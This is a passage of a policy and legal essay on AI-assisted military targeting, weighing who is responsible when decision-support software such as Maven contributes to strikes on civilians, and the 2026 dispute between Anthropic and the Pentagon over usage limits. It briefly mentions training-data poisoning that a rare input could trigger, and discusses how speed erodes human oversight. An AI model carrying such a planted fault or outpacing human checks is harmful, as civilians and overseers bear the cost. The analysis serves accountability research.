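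### Was speed the problem?

On 16 September 2026, two days before Bloomberg published its investigation, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier. Witnesses warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them, so human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

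The Gaza accounts fit this warning well, because an analyst with 20 seconds can approve a name but can hardly investigate it. Minab fits it only partly. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmation, but the analyst's note had been available since 2019, and the entry had remained through several reviews long before there was any time pressure. An extra hour on 27 February would have helped only if someone had used it to look outside the targeting database.

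Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight when systems work at machine speed. He wants allies to redesign it and agree now which judgements must stay with people. One useful change for a case like Minab would be to suspend any target with an unresolved warning until a named officer clears it, because under pressure it is easier to ignore an alert than to sign a statement that it is wrong.

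### What each person lacked

The table lists what people in each role seem to have lacked. Training is the hardest item to judge. Some Maven users misunderstood what the software checked, but it is not publicly known what course they had taken, if any.

| Role | Gaza, if the unnamed sources are right | Minab, on the reporting so far |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst or operator | Time, and any requirement to examine the evidence behind a name | Current data; for some, a correct understanding of what Maven checks |
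| Analyst who noticed an error | No public account | A way to get the correction into the targeting database |
| Approving commander | An explanation of why each person was on the list | Current data and time; reportedly had a warning and the authority to stop |
| Legal adviser | Too little evidence to tell | Probably current data; what the adviser saw is unknown |
| Civilian-harm specialist | Too little evidence to tell | Staff, and a part in the review |
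| Senior leader | Information on how analysts had derived the intelligence | Unclear how far up the warnings went |
| Developer | Too little evidence to tell | Possibly knowledge of what users expected; Anthropic also lacked records of use |

Israeli commanders could have required longer reviews, and American commanders could have removed the school from the list, so lack of authority was not the main problem in either case. The 2019 analyst is the exception, because they could record a doubt but could not get it to the planners, and so had no practical power to stop anything.

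### Could it have happened without AI?

A very similar mistake happened without such a system in 1999, during the Kosovo war, when an American air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had relied on outdated maps and believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

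Better use of AI might have saved the school. Albergotti argues that software can take in far more information than human analysts and that a simple internet search would have revealed the mistake. This is plausible because software is good at dull work that people skip, such as comparing 1,000 entries with public maps. But the search would have helped only if somebody had acted on the result, and commanders had reportedly bypassed other warnings that didn't require advanced AI.

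It is harder to say whether this strike would have happened without Maven. The software may have allowed Centcom to attack more sites on the first day than its staff could check, and its recommendation may have made an old entry look recently reviewed. The public record does not show whether the building was already on an opening-day strike plan that people had drawn up without Maven. If it was, the software probably made little difference. If it was only one of thousands of old entries until Maven ranked it, the case against relying on the software is much stronger.

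## Can operators and commanders be held responsible for a decision that AI shaped?

People supplied the target for the Minab strike and people approved the attack, whether or not Maven made the strike more likely. The word "responsible" has several senses, and someone in their position can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

A person is morally responsible for a harm if others can fairly blame them for it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that this requires control, which means that the person knew the relevant facts and was free to choose between suitable alternatives. *Meaningful human command* (2023) adds that the person must have been able to act on that choice as events unfolded. Not knowing the facts excuses a person only if they could not reasonably have found them out.

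Within an organisation, people are accountable for carrying out their assigned duties. They must explain themselves to a superior who can discipline, retrain or remove them. Even people who did nothing wrong can be held accountable, as when a commander loses a post because of what happened under their command.

Criminal liability is much narrower, because a prosecutor must prove that the person committed a defined offence with the state of mind it requires. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. An officer who honestly believed that a building was a barracks has normally not committed this crime, even if the belief was careless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. National military law can go further, and British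 and American law punish negligent performance of a duty.

A state is responsible if it breaks an international obligation. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, so nobody has to identify a guilty individual first. A state may therefore owe compensation for a strike even if no court could find anyone guilty of a crime. But a mistaken strike is not automatically a breach, because the law of war requires care rather than a particular result.

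### What the law requires before an attack

Additional Protocol I sets out the three rules that matter most. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but Wolf (2025) says in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify is likely part of customary law, which binds states whether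 or not they have joined the treaty.

Bad data can make a proportionality assessment wrong. If every record describes a school as a depot, the commander's estimate of civilian harm will leave out the children inside, and the attack will look proportionate. This kind of error therefore has to be caught during verification.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage of the targeting process, since a mistake at any stage can kill a civilian. With a program like Lavender, which scored people on how likely they were to be militants, someone first decides that members of an armed group are lawful targets. Someone then chooses to look for them with software instead of human analysts, and selects the features that count as signs of membership, such as frequent changes of phone. The program then proposes a name for an analyst to confirm, and the force must still find the right person.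 Wolf imagines a force that carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target, then bombs it from so high up that pilots cannot tell it from similar civilian factories. If the duty ended once the factory was found to be a lawful target, the careful legal work would protect nobody.

On this reading, the law can apply to people who never see an individual target. Whoever sets the score at which the program proposes a name is arguably planning attacks. Suppose, adapting one of Wolf's examples, that a strict threshold finds 500 of 1,000 real militants and 99 per cent of the names it proposes are correct, so the list includes about 5 civilians. A looser threshold finds 900 militants and is right 90 per cent of the time, so its list of 1,000 names includes 100 civilians. Of the 495 names the looser threshold adds, about 95 are wrong, or nearly one in five, but a commander who hears only "90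 per cent" will not learn this.

"Feasible" means practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf understands this as weighing the civilians a precaution would spare against its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff, danger to troops or missed targets. Suppose a slower method would halve the errors among 1,000 proposals. It would remove 100 errors if 20 per cent of the proposals were wrong, but only 5 if 1 per cent were. The same delay could be compulsory in the first case and optional in the second. This comparison requires an error rate, so Wolf treats measuring it as the first possible precaution. A force that has never measured it has little basis for saying a further check was not worth the time.

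### When is it reasonable to rely on a machine?

The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, not by what investigators learned later. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* notes that this standard leaves them considerable room for judgement. Commanders have always relied on maps, radio reports and intercepts that they could not check themselves, so relying on software is not careless in itself.

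A non-binding declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on commanders to use "appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as making a conscious decision about the particular case, informed by what the system does, the user's training on it, the target and its surroundings, and the law. In practice, relying on the system seems reasonable if tests support using it this way in these conditions, no warning is unresolved, and someone has made whatever further checks time allowed.

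An analyst can check the program's answer by looking at its data again and judging whether the answer seems right, which Wolf calls a human plausibility test. He doubts that anyone could retrace a score built from many features in the time usually available. It is usually better to check the answer against evidence the program has not used, such as a reading from a second sensor or a newer picture, because that evidence need not share the program's mistake.

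The age of the evidence is among the easiest things to check. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, Israeli commanders must consider sensor data, the timestamps on images and intercepted communications before adding their own judgement. This standard is sensible but hard to reconcile with the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described to +972 Magazine.

Lack of time is the usual defence for not checking. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a force that deliberately compresses the time for verification cannot use lack of time as an excuse. Wolf, by contrast, treats delay as a military disadvantage that a state may weigh. The two positions are compatible if the disadvantage has to be real. Waiting ten minutes may let a mobile launcher fire, but a building will still be there tomorrow, so a commander who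 skips a check on a building because headquarters wants more targets by noon has a much weaker defence.

Refusing to use a machine can also breach the duty. Wolf quotes a committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The committee concluded that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. If a force already has software that compares old and new satellite images, and tests show that it catches outdated entries, striking a fixed site without running it looks hard to justify. The duty is weaker if the tool is untested in the conditions at hand or if using it would reveal the attack. The same duty may require a force to use human analysts instead, even though they are slower, if they make fewer mistakes than the software and there is time.

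*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that the law is changing as AI spreads. Commanders will probably lose some of their room for judgement as a result. For example, once most headquarters automatically check the age of records, a commander who does not will find it hard to appear reasonable.

### Why software is not a subordinate

Commanders can also be held criminally responsible for crimes their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly. The prosecutor must also show that the commander knew or should have known about the crime and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, stop or report it. *AI Enabled Weapons* (Jenks and Roff, 2022) explains that the commander need not have shared the subordinate's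 guilty state of mind.

The doctrine of command responsibility does not fit an AI system treated as a subordinate. Software has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime for which the commander could answer. A commander can switch it off but cannot punish it or deter it with the threat of punishment. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack the technical knowledge to foresee how an autonomous weapon will behave, which makes the "should have known" test harder to apply. That difficulty is smaller for decision support, because a commander who does not understand the model can still easily find out that analysts have 20 seconds for each name.

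The analysts, unlike the software, are the commander's subordinates. If they approve people they believe to be civilians as targets and the commander does nothing, command responsibility applies as it would without AI. But if they honestly believe a false label, they have probably committed no crime, and command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) call the result an accountability "chasm". Some writers would close it with strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy would prefer that judges adapt command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes. Jenks and Roff also think that command responsibility will have to change for weapons that use AI. Requiring some fault is fairer to commanders, who would otherwise face prison for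 errors they could not have prevented. But both doctrines normally require that someone else committed a crime, and nobody commits one when an honest mistake passes from a database to a commander. A national law that made it an offence to seriously neglect the duty to verify would address the problem more directly.

### The responsibility gap

A harder problem arises if nobody deserves even moral blame. Matthias explains that with an ordinary machine, a manual describes what it will do, and a person who operates it accordingly takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is therefore to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. This division of responsibility breaks down when a machine keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from experience which ground is safe, then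 drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer could not have predicted what it would learn. Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible. The programmers could not predict its choices and may have warned its buyers that it could choose wrongly. The officer who launched it did not control what it chose. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but too immature to bear responsibility themselves. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, since he holds that a war can be just only if someone can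 answer for the deaths in it. He allows for occasional accidents that are nobody's fault, but objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

This argument has to change when a person makes the decision. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. The commander who approves a target, for example, has the control that Sparrow's officer lacked. Many detectors also stay fixed between updates, so testers can learn how often a given version fails, which they could not do for the vehicle on Mars.

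Sparrow himself accepts that human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he adds that a version of it returns when people rely heavily on information from an AI. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot controls the weapon but does not know what the target really is, and fair blame requires both control and knowledge. With decision support, the gap in responsibility therefore comes mainly from a lack of knowledge, and it exists only to the extent that the person has a good excuse for not knowing. That excuse may be excellent for a pilot with two seconds to decide but is usually poor for a planner with two days.

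Matthias considers having an expert check every output. He rejects this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, because nobody would need the machine if there were an expert for every machine. His argument is less convincing for image detection, because checking the boxes the software draws on a thousand hours of video takes far less time than watching the video, so the software can save labour even with review. The argument applies better to a score based on someone's phone and contacts, where a proper check might mean repeating most of the work.

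Failure to discover who was at fault can also be mistaken for a responsibility gap, in which nobody was at fault. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the concern that teams of people and machines distribute agency in ways that obscure responsibility. Good records can solve the practical problem of finding out who was at fault, but they can't close a real gap.

### Sharing responsibility, fielding a system and signing in advance

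One reply to Sparrow is that armed forces have never depended on finding a single responsible person. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility, even for autonomous weapons. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) similarly observes that people make moral decisions throughout the chain, and that it may sometimes be impossible to assign responsibility to a single person. This describes headquarters work well, but the danger is that each person accepts only a share of the responsibility and nobody feels obliged to stop a strike. Sharing responsibility works only if each person has a specific duty and cannot assume that someone else has done it.

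Another reply focuses on the people who put the system into service. Human Rights Watch argues that those who field a system without understanding its behaviour well enough cannot comply with the law. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports this reply. We may not blame a child for a killing, but we readily blame the adults who recruited the child, and recruiting children under 15 is itself a war crime. Those who field a poorly understood system also made a choice, and they had months to consider it. There is some international support for considering these earlier decisions. As Khachatryan notes, the UN General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that humanitarian law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The resolution does not bind states or specify which person must do what at each stage.

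A bolder proposal is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a senior military or political figure could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do. This duty would come with high office, and informed consent would make it fair. They do not endorse using such robots, but argue that the responsibility gap is not by itself a reason to forbid them.

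Under the proposal, whoever signs in advance would have to explain any harm, resign or arrange compensation, which would give them good reason to ask hard questions before signing. This would close a gap in accountability, but signing cannot make someone guilty, so any gap in moral blame would remain. If a minister accepts responsibility for a well-tested system and an unforeseeable fault kills a family, the minister owes the survivors an answer but has not wronged them in the way a reckless officer would have. A criminal court should not convict someone merely for having volunteered to take responsibility.

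### What British policy asks for

JSP 936 combines parts of all three replies. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that people remain responsible for the lawful and ethical use of AI, and that the operator or duty holder is not solely responsible for how a system behaves (paragraph 56). Those who govern the project must identify responsible people "at all the right levels" over the whole life of the system and get agreement on each person's responsibilities (paragraph 57). For example, one person might be responsible for the correctness of the training data. For every agreed context of use, the project must state where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible and accountable (paragraph 58).

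When AI moves from one organisation to another, such as from development into operations, the outgoing Responsible AI Senior Officer must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper accountability mechanisms. The incoming officer must "understand and accept the risk" of using the product (paragraph 102). Because acceptance has to rest on understanding, an officer who signs without learning that the software never checks the age of a record has not really met the requirement.

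The policy leaves each organisation to define the roles, so two units could divide the same work differently and both comply. It gives training data as an example of a contributing factor, but an operational failure may come from a live database that somebody connects later. The ministry's definition of software includes "all relevant data", so a careful team would name someone responsible for that database too.

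British policy aims for meaningful human control, which requires people to be involved enough to direct a system's effects and be accountable for them. The phrase is most familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) cites a definition by Miller, who equates meaningful human control with the control a commander needs to meet their legal duties, which includes understanding the weapon's purpose and limits.

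It is a less precise guide for decision support. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports a panel discussion in which the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska objected that the phrase invites a yes-or-no answer and assumes that human judgement can be separated from the machine's influence. A user with five hours will interact with a system very differently from one with a single hour. Her objection is sound, because a person always approves the output of a decision support system, so every case would pass a simple test of whether someone is in control. It is more useful to ask whether that person had the time, information and authority to reach a different decision.

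Without those things, a person may be there mainly to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the technology's nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Early news coverage concentrated on human error, even though the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, a valve had jammed open, and managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks.

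*Meaningful human command* calls a soldier in this position a "cooked apple", as distinct from a bad apple, who knowingly does wrong. Armed forces should take the warning seriously because software records an operator's clicks far more reliably than a general's pressure to act quickly. But not every operator who makes a mistake is taking the blame for others. An analyst who had an hour to check and a second sensor to check with, but used neither, deserves some of the blame.

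### The depot that became a market

An invented case shows how these accounts differ. An army uses a tool that combines a target database with drone images. The database lists a walled site as a vehicle depot, but the entry is 26 months old and the site is now a food market. A database manager received a report of the change eight months ago and never processed it. The integrator set the tool to accept vehicle labels with a score of at least 0.5 at known military sites and at least 0.8 elsewhere. The screen shows the date of each image but not the age of the database entry. When a drone films a refrigerated lorry in the yard, the detector labels it a missile carrier with a score of 0.6, which the tool accepts only because the database lists the site as military.

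Headquarters expects the analyst to clear 40 proposals an hour, or one every 90 seconds. The analyst sees a long vehicle at a listed depot and confirms the label. The site reaches the commander on a list of 12, with a note that two sources support it. The sources are not independent, because the old entry lowered the threshold for the new label. The commander reads the list for twenty minutes, asks nothing about dates and approves it for the next morning, when the strike kills 14 traders.

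Checking the site against a recent satellite picture would have taken five minutes and revealed the market stalls. The analyst would have needed more than three hours to do this for all 40 proposals, but the commander could have had all 12 sites checked in an hour, with the rest of the night to spare.

| Person | Main duty | Moral blame | Accountability within the army | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
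| Database manager | Keep entries current | Considerable, unless the backlog was unmanageable | Must explain the unprocessed report | War crime very unlikely; possible neglect of duty |
| Integrator | Show the age of entries; test the lower threshold | Considerable, because the danger was foreseeable | Must explain the settings and the screen | War crime very unlikely |
| Analyst | Check each label as far as time allows | Little | Must explain the confirmation, and can point to the pace | War crime very unlikely |
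| Commander | Do everything feasible to verify | Considerable, given the time and authority available | Answers for the strike as a whole | War crime unlikely without awareness of the risk; possible neglect of duty |
| Headquarters staff who fielded the tool | Approve only tested uses; set a workable pace | Considerable | Must explain the approval and the pace | War crime very unlikely; possible neglect of duty |

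The state has probably broken the law, because a five-minute check on a fixed site was feasible and nobody did it. It would owe compensation to the traders' families without having to divide the blame among its staff. If the integrator works for a company, the company's liability is a separate question.

An international court would probably convict nobody, but this is not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because several people could have known the truth and prevented the strike. Sparrow's doubt about the pilot hardly excuses this commander, who had all night to check information beyond the display. Schulzke's approach would divide responsibility along the chain of command, while focusing on who fielded the system would shift more of it to headquarters and the integrator. Under a blank check, a senior officer who had never heard of the depot would have to answer for the deaths. Applying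 JSP 936 would mean examining the months before the strike and whether anyone had accepted responsibility for the database and the lower threshold.

*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case prepared with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, considers a similar strike based on flawed data. It divides responsibility between the developer and the force that deploys the system, but keeps commanders "ultimately accountable" for their actions. That rule is reasonable for deciding who must answer to the army, but investigators would assign blame badly if they took it to mean that the commander's fault cancelled everyone else's. They would do even worse if they started from the software log, which would lead them first to the analyst, who deserves the least blame.

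Small changes to the facts would alter these judgements. If the screen had shown a warning that the entry was over two years old and the commander had dismissed it, the integrator would deserve less blame and the commander more. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt might then consider convicting the commander. If instead the lorry had looked like a missile carrier about to fire, five minutes might have been too long to wait. The commander might deserve no blame, and the state might have broken no rule on verification that day. The database manager and the integrator would be no less at fault, because they had months to prevent the mistake.

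## What do developers owe, and what say do they keep over use?

In the market case, the integrator who lowered the threshold and the people who trained the detector might have worked for private companies. None of them would take part in the strike, but they would have information about the software that the army needed. An army has the best chance of getting that information before it signs the contract, while it can still buy from someone else.

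### What a buyer can require

Section 8 of JSP 936 contains the UK Ministry of Defence's rules on suppliers. AI from suppliers must meet the same standard of confidence as AI that the ministry builds itself. Where a supplier's evidence falls short, project teams may have to set up extra assurance work. Most developers also build on other companies' tools, models and data, and they must give "compelling arguments" that these have not undermined confidence in the product. A company that adds a military interface to another company's language model must therefore make these arguments about a model it did not train and may be unable to inspect.

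The table compares what a buyer needs with what JSP 936 provides. The last column is based on how software companies generally protect their business.

| What the buyer needs | What JSP 936 provides | How secrecy can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of competence | Suppliers must show that they can deliver to the level of confidence the use requires | Seldom a serious obstacle, though work for other armed forces may be classified |
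| Origins of the data | Teams must document the origin of all training and test data, including third parties' | Makers of language models often treat their training data as a trade secret |
| Known weaknesses | Models must come with enough information to judge the risk, which should include known errors | A frank list can help rivals, attackers and people who sue |
| Notice of updates | No duty on suppliers in section 8, although teams must retest after an update | A maker may not want to reveal what it changed |
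| Access for testers | Contracts should consider access to data, algorithms and models | The trained model may be the company's most valuable asset |
| Help after an incident | No duty in section 8 | Logs and engineers' messages can expose a company to claims |

The rule on data origins is among the strictest, and makers of general-purpose language models would struggle to meet it because they train on vast amounts of web text and may not know who wrote much of it. Taken literally, the rule could exclude most commercial chatbots from any work the policy covers. As a workable compromise, an independent expert could inspect the maker's records under a confidentiality agreement and report only on what matters to the buyer. The buyer can also use its own secret data to test how well the model performs, without learning how the maker built it. But such tests could easily miss a fault that an enemy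 had planted in the training data and that only a rare input would trigger, which is one of the dangers the rule is meant to prevent.

A careful team can write the two missing duties into the contract. The contract could require the supplier to give 30 days' notice of each new version and keep the old one available until testers have passed its replacement. It could also require the supplier to preserve its records after a suspected unlawful strike and send an engineer within two days. JSP 936 also recommends settling who owns the data, models and tests, and checking whether foreign export controls could stop Britain from modifying or even operating what it has bought.

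### Who knows what about Claude

Knowledge of Anthropic's language model Claude in military use is divided among Anthropic, cloud companies and the Pentagon. The most detailed public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. After Anthropic trains a model and hands it over, cloud companies and the Pentagon test it on realistic prompts before approving it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once installed, the model does not change until a new one replaces it. Anthropic cannot read users' prompts, alter the model or switch it off. One safeguard scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

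The integrator, which for Maven is Palantir, knows which data reach the model and how its answers appear on the screen. The command knows what its staff asked, which answers they used and what happened afterwards.

Suppose a staff officer asks for a ranked list of enemy missile batteries. The maker knows from its own tests that the model tends to treat undated records as current. The integrator knows that its link to the target database drops the dates. The command has a report that one battery left its site last week, but nobody has entered the report in the database. Someone who knew all three facts could predict that the model will rank the empty site near the top of the list, but the maker, the integrator and the command each know only one.

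Müller and colleagues argue that bringing such facts together is the integrator's job. Developers tend to know little about military affairs and users little about the technology, so the integrator has to understand both. When something goes wrong, people usually blame a design fault or user error and overlook the connection between the two. The paper gives the example of Japanese naval codes in 1942, whose users kept reusing the same codewords for places. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" meant Midway, so they had a false message sent saying that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Training the users better could have prevented this without changing the underlying mathematics.

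Müller and colleagues recommend involving integrators before anyone builds the model, making their training mandatory, and having them talk regularly with users for as long as the system is in service. They were writing about decisions to go to war, but knowledge is divided in much the same way in a targeting headquarters. Integrators also need permission to share what they learn, since it may include the maker's commercial secrets or the command's classified information. Security clearances can solve part of this problem. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike.

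### The "any lawful use" instruction

Suppliers have also tried to limit what customers do with their models. Many have a usage policy, which lists purposes the customer agrees not to use the product for. In the January 2026 strategy that treated testing as a possible "blocker", Hegseth directed the Department of War to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" wording to every contract for AI services.

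This wording removes the supplier's list of restrictions and leaves the law as the limit. The model may still refuse some requests, because the wording does not change its training. It mainly affects cases where the law is unclear, which the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide, often in secret.

It also matters because some important limits are set by policy, not law. A Pentagon directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress. If the Pentagon loosened this rule, a contract for any lawful use would allow whatever the new version allowed, while a contract with its own ban on autonomous killing would keep that ban.

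### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic already gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon's chatbot portal, officials asked the company to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, with both bans still in place.

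Anthropic gave different reasons for each. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers.

The Pentagon held that no supplier could veto lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He was troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president,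 Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a company from sensitive contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

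The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The attack on Iran, in which American forces used Maven with Claude inside it, began a day later. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. But on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

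The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under the narrower law, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. She held that the law is aimed at covert acts and doesn't cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with installed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

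Government lawyers had already conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. They also said that this designation would not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The Pentagon won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read this law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the customer needs, whatever their motive. The majority thought Anthropic's lack of a back door did not matter, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon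 cannot keep using old ones for ever. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting deliberate subversion and deceit, not a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers may use its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning.

The two rulings had different outcomes but conflict only in part. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The courts disagree about motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals majority found a dispute over a contract term.

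The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to grant one. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

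### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said publicly that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, and that law and Pentagon policy already reflected these principles. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor, so the memo is weak evidence of what the contract contains. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are also on the Pentagon's portal. The January instruction applies to all AI contracts, but much less is known about these companies' exact terms than about Anthropic's.

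If Altman's description is right, the main difference is whether the limits go further than current law and policy. A limit that only repeats existing rules places no new restriction on the Pentagon today. If the rules change, its effect depends on whether the contract preserves the old rule or follows the new one.

The companies' limits may also work differently. Anthropic's were contractual promises that it could not monitor or enforce. A technical layer can block forbidden requests, but also lawful ones in an emergency. It is therefore odd that the Pentagon treated Anthropic's terms as an "operational veto", because a contract term cannot stop a model during an operation.

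### Who should set the limits?

There are good reasons for elected governments and the law to decide how the armed forces use AI. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board. A supplier sees little of an operation, and a headquarters that used five models could face five different sets of rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty when a supplier of critical software "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it.

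This principle works best where there is a law and someone outside the armed forces can enforce it. Where no law covers a use, leaving the decision to the law in practice leaves it to the Pentagon. Company limits are a poor substitute for law because they disappear when the Pentagon changes supplier. If Congress thinks AI should not conduct mass surveillance of Americans or kill without human approval, it could pass a statute, which would bind every supplier and every later administration until Congress repealed it.

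A maker's right to refuse is easiest to defend when the product is unreliable. Relying at dusk on a detector that works only in daylight can be lawful, but it is a bad idea. A supplier that warns against this is disclosing a known weakness, which JSP 936 calls for. But the buyer may know more about the mission, and an unreliable tool can be better than the alternative, for example when a ship is under missile attack and there may be no time for a person to approve each shot. The maker therefore owes a clear warning and evidence for it, and the officer who owns the risk should then decide. If the maker still thinks the use is too dangerous, it can decline to supply the product for it.

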